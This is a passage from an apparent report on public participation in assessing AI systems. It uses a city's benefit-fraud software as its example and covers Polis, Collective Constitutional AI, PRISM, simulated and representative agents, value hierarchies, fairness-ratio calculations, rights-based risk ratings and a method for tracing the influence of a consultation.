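For example, Blair and colleagues used data from 2,836 French voters who, in 2007, could approve as many of the 12 presidential candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou won approval from 47% of them, including people who otherwise disagreed with one another, but the researchers' version of the Polis method ranked him 11th.

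Missing votes are another problem, because participants in a typical Polis conversation cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid votes from the French data in the way Polis would, the rankings at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the true ones. They propose dropping the single map. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn, splits participants into those who accept it and those who reject it, and checks how much support the scored statement has on both sides. It then averages the results. Two versions of this method were much more robust to missing votes.

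A statement may also score highly without settling the policy question. In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, the Polis formula selected a worry that customers would have to pay more and might spend less. One of the new measures selected a statement that something had to be done about inequality and that the plan was a good but imperfect start. The other selected a statement that businesses should pay a livable wage. A council member who read all three would learn more about public opinion in the city, but not how high to set the wage. The Computational Democracy Project's own guide covers the danger of engineering false consensus.

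The biggest limitation for an assessor is that the opinion groups the software finds are not the same as the groups the system affects. Residents who need an interpreter may be scattered across several opinion groups, which would hide the fact that most of them oppose a statement. The city should therefore publish support for each condition among the affected groups it has listed as well as among the opinion groups. This again requires over-sampling the smallest affected groups.

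### Collective Constitutional AI

In the best-known attempt to turn Polis results into the behaviour of an AI system, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public in 2023 to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers, but the company had put that list together itself.

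For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything it judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Using Polis, they found two opinion groups.

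The team kept the statements with the highest scores, down to 0.723. With two groups, that corresponds to about 85% agreement in each. The team chose this cut-off without basing it on any public judgement, because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two models easier to compare. The average participant voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements. Blair and colleagues found Polis rankings unreliable at that rate. They didn't test this dataset, but their result is a reason to distrust the order of statements close to the cut-off.

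About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and was more likely to describe good behaviour than to forbid bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
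|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Likeness to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

People who compared the models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the model with public input resembled the public less. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions, as a rule about impartiality would require. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so an assessor shouldn't test a system against the public's opinions when the public has asked for neutrality.

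The experiment showed that public input needn't make a model less capable, but the team had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The team also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. These conflicts are the whole difficulty with the fraud software. Nearly everyone wants both fewer frauds and fewer false accusations, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

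*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the move towards more democratic training but objects that it is still a form of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support partly answers this objection, because neither opinion group could impose a rule on the other. However, a minority too small or too scattered to form a group did not have this protection.

### Disagreement across countries

Huang and colleagues asked only Americans and found fairly little polarisation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately looked for disagreement in a larger international project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to raise some that touched on their values or would divide people where they lived. At the start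 of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models.

Before the conversations, people largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They differed widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54. People also disagreed when they asked the same thing. For example, 14 people, half of them religious, asked whether God exists.

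People's rankings of the models varied by location. Compared with their overall positions, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, Llama-7B seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave quite unstable rankings. People in different regions also raised different subjects, which may have affected the rankings. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so the differences between whole populations could be larger than those the study found.

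Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. Letting 100 white Americans choose tended to give the US population slightly better results on average than letting a representative 100 choose, but it left non-white Americans worse off. An assessor who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group. No model satisfied a majority, and the most popular one in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models on screen.

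The models in PRISM are long out of date, but the finding about people still matters. A provider that sells one product in many countries should ask for results by country and group before it calculates an average. If people disagree about style, such as how readily a chatbot offers opinions, the provider can let users choose. It can't let claimants choose the rule for stopping benefit payments, because every claimant needs to know the rule in advance and the benefits office has to apply it equally.

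### Software that drafts the group's statement

Language models can now draft a common text, which is slow work for human mediators. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Science* in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts several group statements. It predicts how each participant would rank them and picks one using a voting rule called the Schulze method. Participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Participants often preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

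Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, questions what that finding means but doesn't dispute it. A high rating could mean that participants had thought through their differences, or that the model had produced wording acceptable enough to all of them. Flechtner suggests a test that could help distinguish the two. Participants rate arguments and rank policies before and after the discussion. The researcher then checks whether pairs of people who agree about the arguments also come to agree about the policies, and whether pairs who disagree about one also disagree about the other. People could then disagree about the fraud software but share an understanding of why.

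In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies also build people's ability to reason and to cope with conflict, and that consensus generators let participants skip the work that builds these abilities. Facilitators they cite say that giving people an AI summary of their own discussion puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between them and what they produced. Chwalisz and colleagues accept summaries as a first draft that a facilitator checks and the group revises. They also see a use for software that flags when an emerging agreement has ignored a strong objection.

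These criticisms matter less for an assessor who mainly needs a workable condition for a contract. Lawyers negotiate such texts every day without the process developing anyone as a citizen. The assessor does need to know whether the agreement is real. As a simple test, the city could give each panel member the draft and ten invented claims, and ask which payments the office may stop. If members who all approved the text answer differently on six of the ten, its wording has hidden their disagreement, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

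### Simulated participants

AI can also take the place of the participants. Some systems give a language model a profile, such as a 62-year-old woman in Busan with a secondary education, and ask it to answer as that person would. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reviews earlier research in which such answers could match a survey's averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt.

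Newer models haven't solved this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models 640 Korean profiles and eight policy questions from national surveys. The models' answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the public's on average. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the people simulated by the main model, GPT-6-sol, differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than chance. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. An assessor looking for harms needs more variety than this, because the claimants the software wrongly flags are often those with unusual problems.

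Jang and colleagues then compared the models with a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the evidence, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people in the first survey. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and after discussion the majority favoured stopping construction with all six models.

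The agents gave polite, reasoned replies to other speakers. Yet agents that couldn't see anyone else's comments ended up with similar views to those that could, so most of the apparent persuasion didn't come from the discussion. The test put the models at a disadvantage because the simulated sessions had no expert witnesses or moderators, and each profile contained only five facts about the person.

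Flechtner reports similar problems in 1,320 discussions among groups of five agents running on models from late 2025. The agents matched human standards of courtesy and justification, but their starting views were only about a third as varied as those of real assemblies. Giving the agents profiles based on real survey answers made their views more varied than people's but did not improve their reasoning as a group.

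### Agents that speak for a real person

Another approach is to interview a real person and have an agent represent them in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 Americans. Each participant went through three processes in random order and in each one helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities.

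| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Represented by an agent | Gave an interview, after which an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one model wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure fits the answers to a satisfaction questionnaire, but the agents closed only about 58% of the gap in the direct comparison of the three processes and about 40% in ratings during the process.

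In "direct discussion", one person talked with four machines, so the study can't show how agents compare with a group of people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that comparison, their opinions were evenly split.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Their agreement doesn't show what they would have said after hearing the other arguments. Participants shifted an average of 15.4% of the budget between priorities after debating in person, and 13.9% after an agent had debated for them. An agent that works from the opening interview has no information about these changes.

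The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could therefore gain an advantage. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about that kind of manipulation.

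In an earlier trial, the agents drafted policies in ordinary language and agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets to force some disagreement. A benefits office that asked agents to write conditions for its software might get the same quick agreement and mistake it for public support.

### Whether a simulated person can stand in for a real one

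Supporters can point out that few people can attend more than one or two panels in their lives, while an agent could represent them in hundreds of decisions. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in discussions that rely on confidential information. In the city's case, an agent might examine details of the software that the vendor won't show to claimants.

If the city wanted participation in order to find harms, simulated claimants can help it prepare. The office could invent 200 households, see which ones the software flags, and use the results to plan its interviews. *AGORA* (2026), a transport-planning project, uses simulated stakeholders only to see how results change under different conditions, and doesn't present them as realistic. Jang and colleagues think simulated discussion may help bring out arguments, though they had no data to check whether those arguments match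 the ones real people would make. Chwalisz and colleagues object to using invented stakeholders in place of testimony from people with experience of the problem.

Legitimacy is harder to obtain by simulating people. Claimants have little reason to accept losing a payment under a rule that simulated claimants approved, and with errors of 20 or 30 points, the approval may not even reflect what real claimants think. Simulation can't satisfy a right to be heard, however accurate the model becomes, because no real person has been heard.

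An agent that speaks for a real claimant is easier to justify, since the claimant can choose to send it and can overrule it. The office might offer such agents to people who can't attend a session because of work or illness. Claimants should read a record of the discussion, correct anything the agent got wrong, and then cast the vote themselves. The office should also give everyone the same model, limit each agent to the same number of words, and change the speaking order every round. These steps would reduce the advantages that Anthis and colleagues measured.

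## Turning a norm into a criterion a system can fail

Suppose the panel, the claimants and the staff union all agree that the fraud software should not put honest people in one group under suspicion far more often than honest people in another. The city still can't test the software against this norm, because it doesn't specify which groups to compare, what counts as suspicion, or how much more often is too often. Somebody has to settle these points before the city signs the contract.

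### From value to threshold

Van de Poel's value hierarchy involves two kinds of work, which he names in slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. "Conceptualization" defines a value so that its general meaning is clear. "Specification" makes the value concrete enough to guide decisions in a particular setting. A philosopher can do much of the conceptualization without knowing the product, but specification requires knowledge of the setting, such as how a benefits office works.

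Delft Design for Values recounts an example of a values hierarchy from chicken husbandry. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it might be that hens should have somewhere to perch. EU law turns that norm into a requirement of at least 15 centimetres of perch per hen. Each level serves the one above, so a reader can also check the hierarchy from the bottom up. A requirement may be unnecessary if nobody can say which norm it serves, and a farmer can ignore a norm that has no requirement under it and still pass an inspection.

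The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) published a more detailed chain for AI, with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). An indicator is often a question, such as whether the provider has documented the training data, and the observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. The ratings feed into a label modelled on the energy label on fridges. The model only describes a system, so regulators and users must decide whether it is acceptable, for instance by demanding a minimum rating for sensitive uses.

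The model's most important point for public participation is that nobody can deduce a lower level from the one above it. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for drinking water than for the fish. Measuring phosphate more precisely won't settle which use should come first. If an assessor asks the public only about values and leaves the lower levels to engineers, the engineers will make most of the value choices.

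VCIO has no separate level for norms. In a 2025 extension of the model, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand add principles between values and criteria because values describe what is good, while principles prescribe how to act. They developed the extended model for a robot that looks for radiological hazards and tried it on face-swapping software. They argue that developers need to adapt any such model to the system and its setting. The extra level is useful because the city has to write down what it owes people before it looks at what the software can measure. Without it, the city might define fairness as whatever ratio the vendor's dashboard displays.

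Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, widen the kinds of evidence that can show whether a system meets a criterion. The evidence can be numbers, such as an error rate; practices, such as a way for people to object to data collection; or documents that tell people how they can use or challenge the system, which the researchers call "signifiers". They also arrange values in a circle to make likely conflicts easy to see, such as the one between privacy and explainability, which are opposite each other. In their life-insurance example, some methods of explaining a decision compare the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details.

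For the fraud software, the whole chain might look like this.

| Level | Entry | The choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Equal treatment | This value matters enough to test |
| Norm | Honest people in one group should not come under suspicion far more often than those in another | Suspicion is a harm even if the money keeps coming |
| Criterion | The software wrongly selects honest claimants at similar rates in groups A and B | These two groups, and rates instead of totals |
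| Indicator | Group B's rate of wrong selection divided by group A's | A ratio instead of a difference |
| Threshold | The software fails above 1.25 | How much inequality to accept |

The threshold of 1.25 is the inverse of the American four-fifths rule (1 divided by 0.8). Choosing a ratio as the measure can decide the result. A system that wrongly selects 20% of honest people in one group and 25% in the other would pass, but one with rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would fail even though it harms far fewer people in both groups. Yurrita and colleagues similarly note that a system with equal error rates can still be unfair if the rates are too high. The city therefore needs a second threshold for the rate itself, such as a maximum of 6% in any group.

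### Whether the indicator measures the norm

An indicator is valid if it measures what the norm is about. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that this is difficult for AI because the things people want to measure are often abstract and disputed. In their example of misinformation, an evaluator can check whether a model's statements are true by looking at its output, but has to study users to find out whether they believe the false ones. Finding out how far those false statements spread requires studying the wider systems in which people use the model.

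Suspicion can also have more or less serious consequences. When a system selects a claimant, one benefits office might only ask for a payslip, while another might stop the payment. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness indicators measure a system's outputs, not what happens to people as a result. If claimants care most about losing money, the indicator should be the share of honest claimants whose payments stop.

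A group may complain less because its members can't read the letter or have given up, so complaints are an unreliable indicator, even though the office already counts them. The rate of wrong selections can also mislead, because it depends on what the office calls irregular. If the office started counting a missing middle name as an irregularity, some wrong selections would be reclassified as right and the rate would fall, although the software would still select the same people.

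The city can test an indicator before relying on it. Claimants and caseworkers could pick twenty past cases they agree were unfair and twenty they agree were fair, and the auditor could check whether the indicator separates the two groups. After the launch, the auditor can compare the indicator with a separate measure, such as successful appeals. If the indicator improves for a year while successful appeals keep rising, the city should stop trusting it until someone finds out why.

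The norm may also change. Weidinger and colleagues describe how car safety came to include "crashworthiness", which Europe later widened to cover the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A car that did well by the older standard could therefore do badly by the newer one. For the same reason, a criterion for AI should have a review date.

### A worked case: 10,000 benefit claims

Suppose the city tests the software on 10,000 past claims. The city counts a claim as irregular if the records show a mistake or fraud that affected the payment, so irregular claims outnumber the 200 frauds the panel considered. "Honest" claimants here are those whose claims were correct.

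| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Irregular claims | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Honest claimants | 7,600 | 1,800 |
| Claims selected | 600 (7.5%) | 300 (15%) |
| Rightly selected | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly selected | 360 | 180 |
| Share of selections that are right | 40% | 40% |
| Share of irregular claims found | 60% | 60% |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly selected | 4.7% | 10% |

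Overall accuracy is a poor indicator here. The software classifies 9,220 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 92.2%. Software that never selected anybody would score 94%, because 9,400 of the claims are in order.

The vendor can say that the software treats the groups equally, since the claims it selects are equally likely to be irregular in both groups and it finds the same share of each group's irregular claims. An honest claimant in group B can reply that the software is more than twice as likely to select her as it is to select an honest claimant in group A. Both statements are correct, and improving the software would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

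Let N be the number of claims in a group and p the share that are irregular. Let d be the share of irregular claims that the software finds, and r the share of the claims it selects that are irregular.

- Right selections: d × p × N
- All selections: d × p × N / r
- Wrong selections: d × p × N × (1 − r) / r
- Honest claimants: (1 − p) × N

Dividing wrong selections by honest claimants gives the rate at which the software wrongly selects honest people:

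d × (1 − r) / r × p / (1 − p)

The software has the same d and r in both groups, so the first part of the formula is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.9 for each. The last part is the number of irregular claims for each honest one, which is 400 / 7,600 = 1/19 in group A and 200 / 1,800 = 1/9 in group B. The rates are therefore 0.9 / 19 = 4.7% in group A and 0.9 / 9 = 10% in group B, a ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1.

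The ratio depends only on p, each group's "base rate" of irregularity. Suppose better software found 90% of irregular claims in both groups and was right in 80% of its selections. It would wrongly select 1.2% of honest people in A and 2.5% in B, a large improvement for both groups, but the ratio would still be 2.1. If the base rates differ and d and r are the same for both groups, the rates of wrong selection can match only if the software makes no wrong selections or finds no irregular claims.

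The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of software that predicts reoffending. Journalists and the software's vendor had used different measures and reached opposite conclusions about whether the software was fair to Black defendants. Yurrita and colleagues also note that some definitions of fairness conflict, so no system can satisfy them all at once. An assessor who requires a system to be "fair" on every measure therefore sets a criterion that almost any real system will fail.

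### What a cap of 1.25 costs

Suppose the panel caps the ratio at 1.25, and the city insists that 40% of selections in each group must still be correct. If nothing changes in group A, the software may wrongly select at most 5.9% of honest claimants in group B, or 106 people instead of 180. With 40% of selections correct, it would also find 71 of group B's 200 irregular claims, or about 36%, instead of 120. The cap therefore spares 74 honest people from wrongful selection and leaves 49 more irregular claims undiscovered. Panel members should see both numbers before they vote, because they can't work out either from the cap alone.

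What the city gives up depends on which of the other measures it holds fixed. If the office required a higher score before selecting anyone in group B, it would drop the lowest-scoring claims first, and a larger share of the remaining selections would be right. If that share rose to 50%, the office could select 212 claims in B, 106 of them rightly, and would miss only 14 more irregular claims than before. But the office would then be using a higher cut-off for B than for A, which may itself be unlawful discrimination, for example if the groups are defined by ethnicity.

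The office could also lower the ratio by treating group A worse. If it wrongly selected 608 honest people in A instead of 360, A's rate would be 8% and the ratio would be 1.25. Nobody in group B would be better off. The maximum of 6% in any group would prevent this, because both groups' rates would exceed it.

Some remedies avoid these trade-offs by changing the situation the software measures. If many irregular claims in group B are mistakes caused by a form that exists in only one language, translating the form could reduce B's base rate. If that rate fell to 5%, the gap would disappear without any change to d or r. The office could also make a wrong selection less harmful by phoning people before it asks for documents. An assessor who presents only the cap leaves out options that claimants might prefer.

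### How sure the city can be

The rates in the table are exact for these 10,000 claims, but the city wants to know how the software will treat future claims. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.1 runs from about 1.8 to 2.5. The whole interval is above the cap of 1.25, so the software clearly fails. In a pilot of only 1,000 claims, the same rates would give an interval of about 1.2 to 3.6, and the vendor could argue that the software might meet the cap.

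Results near the threshold are harder to judge. After the change that leaves 106 wrong selections in group B, the measured ratio is 1.24, which passes if the city ignores the uncertainty, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.5. If the city wants to be 95% confident that the software meets the cap, it should accept a measured ratio no higher than about 1.03. If it instead fails the software only when it is 95% confident of a breach, a measured ratio of up to about 1.47 could pass. The choice between these two rules can therefore matter more than the choice between a cap of 1.2 and one of 1.3, so the panel should also choose the rule before anyone has seen the results.

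A larger test can't correct faulty records. Recorded irregularities depend partly on where investigators looked, and they may have looked harder at group B. Suppose 10% of claims are really irregular in both groups, but past investigators missed half of those in A. The records would show 5% in A and 10% in B, as in the table. If the software selects the missed irregular claims as often as the recorded ones, 240 of A's 360 "wrong" selections are right. The software would then have wrongly selected 120 of A's 7,200 honest people, or 1.7%, compared with 10% in B. The true ratio would be 6, and 80% of selections in A would be right, compared with 40% in B. The equality the vendor pointed to would have come entirely from the bias in the records.

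So the city shouldn't accept different base rates as an explanation for the gap until it has checked them. It could choose claims at random from each group and have caseworkers examine them without seeing the software's scores or, where possible, the claimants' names. If the base rates were 5% in one group and 10% in the other, checking about 430 claims from each would give the city a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

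The city will also need random checks after the launch. The office will normally investigate only the claims the software selects, so it won't learn how many irregular ones the software missed. If auditors checked 500 of the 1,700 unselected claims in group B, they would find about 24 irregular ones. From that they could estimate only that the software finds between 53% and 69% of B's irregular claims. If a contract required it to find at least 60%, auditors would need a larger sample to check whether it did.

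### Rating each right separately

Besides equal treatment, the software affects people's rights to social assistance, privacy and a fair hearing from officials. Assessors often want one overall figure for all these rights, and the simplest way to get one is to score each right and take the average.

Suppose an assessor scores risks from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). The fraud software gets 4 for social assistance, 3 for non-discrimination, 2 for privacy and 1 for fair hearing, for an average of 2.5. If the assessor then adds six rights that the software barely affects and gives each a 1, the average falls to 1.6, even though the software hasn't changed and claimants are just as likely to lose their income. Better encryption would also lower the average by reducing the privacy risk, without helping claimants who can't pay their rent.

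*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) argues that protecting one right cannot make up for harming another, and criticises the scoring in Canada's questionnaire and in HUDERIA. Mantelero's May 2026 guidance for EU-funded researchers applies this principle. It rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and never turns the result into a number, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The guidance states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance".

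The Catalan model works in the same way. In the template from DPD en xarxa, the assessor first rates the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how much of the group the harm could reach. Together these give the likelihood. The assessor then rates how serious the harm would be and how much effort it would take to overcome, which give the severity. Likelihood and severity determine the overall rating for the right being assessed. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero explained that the scale has four levels so that assessors can't choose a middle one.

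Combining ratings through a table of descriptions lets its designers treat two risks differently even when multiplying likelihood by severity would give them the same score. A very unlikely but devastating harm might score 1 × 4 and a moderate harm of moderate likelihood 2 × 2, so both come to 4. Yet a small chance that a family loses its home may deserve a very different response from a moderate chance of a delayed letter. Deciding what goes in each cell also involves value choices, and claimants should be able to see them and object.

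APDCAT's desktop software guides an organisation through this process. As Rijo describes, the user chooses the affected rights, gives four ratings for each, enters the planned safeguards and rates the remaining risk. In the benefits office, a promise that no payment will stop until a caseworker has spoken to the claimant might reduce the risk to social assistance from very high to medium. It might not reduce the risk to non-discrimination, because the software would still wrongly select honest people in group B at twice the rate. Rating each right separately keeps that remaining risk visible in the assessment.

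These ratings are too coarse to replace the ratio. Lowering the ratio from 2.1 to 1.6 would help many people in group B, but the rating for non-discrimination might stay "high". The measured rates are better used as evidence for the ratings. APDCAT also warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

A rating also needs a consequence. The city could decide in advance not to use the software while the remaining risk to any right is high or very high. It will still have to judge whether fighting fraud justifies the risks that remain, but rating each right separately keeps that judgement from being hidden in an average.

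### Recording reasons instead of ratings

Both of Mantelero's methods end with a rating for each right, whereas the process Fourie (2025) proposes in *Deciding How to Respond* ends with a record of arguments. He thinks that AI's effects on society are too uncertain and disputed for a purely technical assessment, and that existing rules focus on risk and have no good way to consider benefits. He would therefore assess whether a system increases or reduces people's freedom, in two senses. "Capability" covers conditions such as health and education that enable people to live dignified lives, and "opportunity" covers the options open to them. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals provide the starting topics.

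The process has three stages. Policymakers, together with representatives of affected people, experts and developers, first agree on the scope, the participants, the standard of evidence and what will happen if they can't reach consensus. A wider group then discusses the system topic by topic. For each topic, participants judge whether the system clearly constrains people, clearly enables them or has mixed effects, and an "argument log" records the reasons and the replies. Before the decision, facilitators check that everyone followed the rules, and interpreters, who explain technical matters and help affected people express their views, check that the record represents people fairly. Finally, the decision-makers apply the agreed rules and publish the decision with its reasons and any unresolved disagreements.

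For the fraud software, an entry under poverty might record the office's argument that recovered money could pay for faster decisions, a claimant's reply that three weeks without income had put her in debt, and a caseworker's observation that the office has never spent recovered money on staff. The Catalan tool would reduce this exchange to a rating, whereas the log preserves it, so a council that reviews the software two years later can check whether the office hired anyone.

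An AI system cannot fail an argument log. Fourie states that the framework is "not a benchmarking or certification tool" and intends it to complement risk assessments. He also acknowledges that using it will almost certainly take a lot of time. Affected people identify themselves in response to an open invitation, which favours those who have time and already know about the system.

The two approaches can work together if the city uses them for different decisions. The argument log suits deciding whether to buy fraud-detection software, which depends on the software's benefits, the alternatives and what sort of benefits office residents want. The ratings help show which rights need protection. The contract then needs criteria like the 1.25 cap, because a vendor can't build software to satisfy the log and a court can't easily enforce it.

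### Norms that resist measurement

Some norms have no good indicator. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Fundamental rights impact assessment* argues that developers cannot hard-code compliance with fundamental rights and that assessors must examine each use separately. The city should still try measurement first, because an office that doesn't want to know the result can use "you can't measure that" as an excuse. The city can measure even fear of claiming, for example, by comparing how many eligible people apply before and after the launch. Where measurement fails, the city has three other ways to write a criterion.

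| What makes the norm hard to measure | What to use instead | Example for the fraud software |
|---|---|---|
| No amount of the practice is acceptable | A ban | The software may not analyse claimants' voices for signs of lying |
| The norm is about how officials treat people | A procedural duty | A caseworker speaks to the claimant before any payment stops |
| The answer depends on weighing particular facts | A reasoned judgement | A named body decides whether using records of stays in a women's refuge is justified |

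A ban suits a practice that people would reject however well it worked. Britain's welfare ministry spent several years testing software that analysed benefit claimants' voices for signs of lying, and dropped it in 2010 because the evidence that it worked wasn't good enough. Someone who thinks the state shouldn't screen claimants this way would object even if the software were 99% accurate, so an accuracy threshold wouldn't satisfy them.

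Bans can also apply to a whole project. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) reviews earlier work on how to judge impact assessments and lists a "no-go clause" as one element. Under this clause, an organisation must not develop, buy or use a system if the assessment finds it too risky or identifies risks that nobody can reduce. In the Catalan template, the question of whether a project involves a practice that the AI Act prohibits comes before any ratings, so a good score elsewhere can't offset a prohibited practice.

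A ban on a specific input is easy to check, but other data can serve as a substitute. If the city forbids the use of nationality, postcode and first language together may reveal much the same thing. An auditor can test for this by trying to predict claimants' nationality from the data the software does use. Bans can also be too broad. A rule against all voice software would stop the office from offering a phone line that turns speech into text for people who can't type.

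A procedural duty suits norms about respect, explanation and the chance to answer an accusation. Yurrita and colleagues show how an assessor might approach contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. People need to know which decisions they can contest, who can do so on their behalf, who is accountable and how the review works. They also need a way to ask questions and record a disagreement. An auditor can check for each of these without measuring how fair the process feels.

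An office may comply with a duty in form without serving its purpose. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that assessing only an organisation's processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. If the duty is to "contact" the claimant, an office could meet it by ringing once and hanging up. The duty should require something specific, such as a conversation in a language the claimant understands, with at least three attempts on different days.

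The city can also test whether human review works. The auditor could put 50 claims known to be correct into the caseworkers' queue as if the software had selected them. If the caseworkers clear 48, the review is protecting people. If they clear only ten, they are probably deferring to the software, and the office fails the duty even if its records show that a caseworker reviewed every case.

Neither a number nor a fixed procedure can answer some questions, such as whether a system serves the public interest. *Impact Matters!* treats the public interest as something communities work out through fair argument, and doesn't claim its audit method can verify it. The audit instead covers conditions outsiders can examine, including whether the project has publicly justified using AI over the alternatives, whether affected people could influence the design, and whether third parties can check the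 results. A project could meet all these conditions and still be a bad idea, so somebody has to make the final judgement.

A reasoned judgement can be as strict as a numerical threshold if the city sets it up properly. For example, records of stays in a women's refuge might explain why a claimant has two addresses and so clear her of suspicion, but they could also endanger her if they reached the wrong person. The city should name the body that will decide and ask it a yes-or-no question, such as "May the software use these records?" The body should hear from people who run refuges and people who have stayed in them, publish its reasons and any dissent without identifying anyone, and set a date for review. The software must not use the records unless the answer is yes.

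The contract should also state that failing any one of these criteria is enough to stop the software. Otherwise the vendor could argue that a ratio of 1.1 makes up for caseworkers who never phone anybody, and the city would again be averaging across criteria.

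## Checking whether participation changed the assessment

After the panel ends, officials write the contract and are free to adopt or drop the panel's conditions. A claimants' group or journalist who wants to know whether participants changed anything will often find only a report of attendance figures and satisfaction scores, which don't show influence. Participation changed the assessment if the final version differs from the one officials would have written on their own. That version doesn't exist, but an outsider can approximate it by comparing documents from before and after the exercise.

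### Tracing each input

For the fraud software, the trace could go as follows.

1. Get the last draft of the assessment or contract from before the exercise.
2. List every request, objection and warning in the transcripts, submissions and vote sheets. Don't rely on the organisers' summary, and include demands not to use the software.
3. Write down which criterion or decision each one bore on.
4. Compare the wording before and after, and mark each input as changed, already planned, rejected or unanswered.
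5. Where nothing changed, copy the reason, with its date and the name of whoever gave it. "Out of scope" is a fair reason only if the invitation set that limit.
6. Show the list to several participants, including dissenters, and ask what is missing.
7. Check at renewal whether the office has kept to the changes in practice.

| Input | Decision it bore on | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
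| Panel: speak to claimants before stopping a payment | Contract terms | Letter only | Conversation required | Changed |
| Panel: cap the ratio of wrong selections at 1.25 | Acceptance test | 1.25 in the draft | 1.25 | Already planned |
| Claimants: translate the form | Service budget | One language | One language | Rejected: no money until next year |
| Union: limit each caseworker's daily reviews | Staffing plan | No limit | No limit | Unanswered |
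| Some claimants: don't buy the software | Purchase | Buy | Buy | Rejected: council published its reasons |

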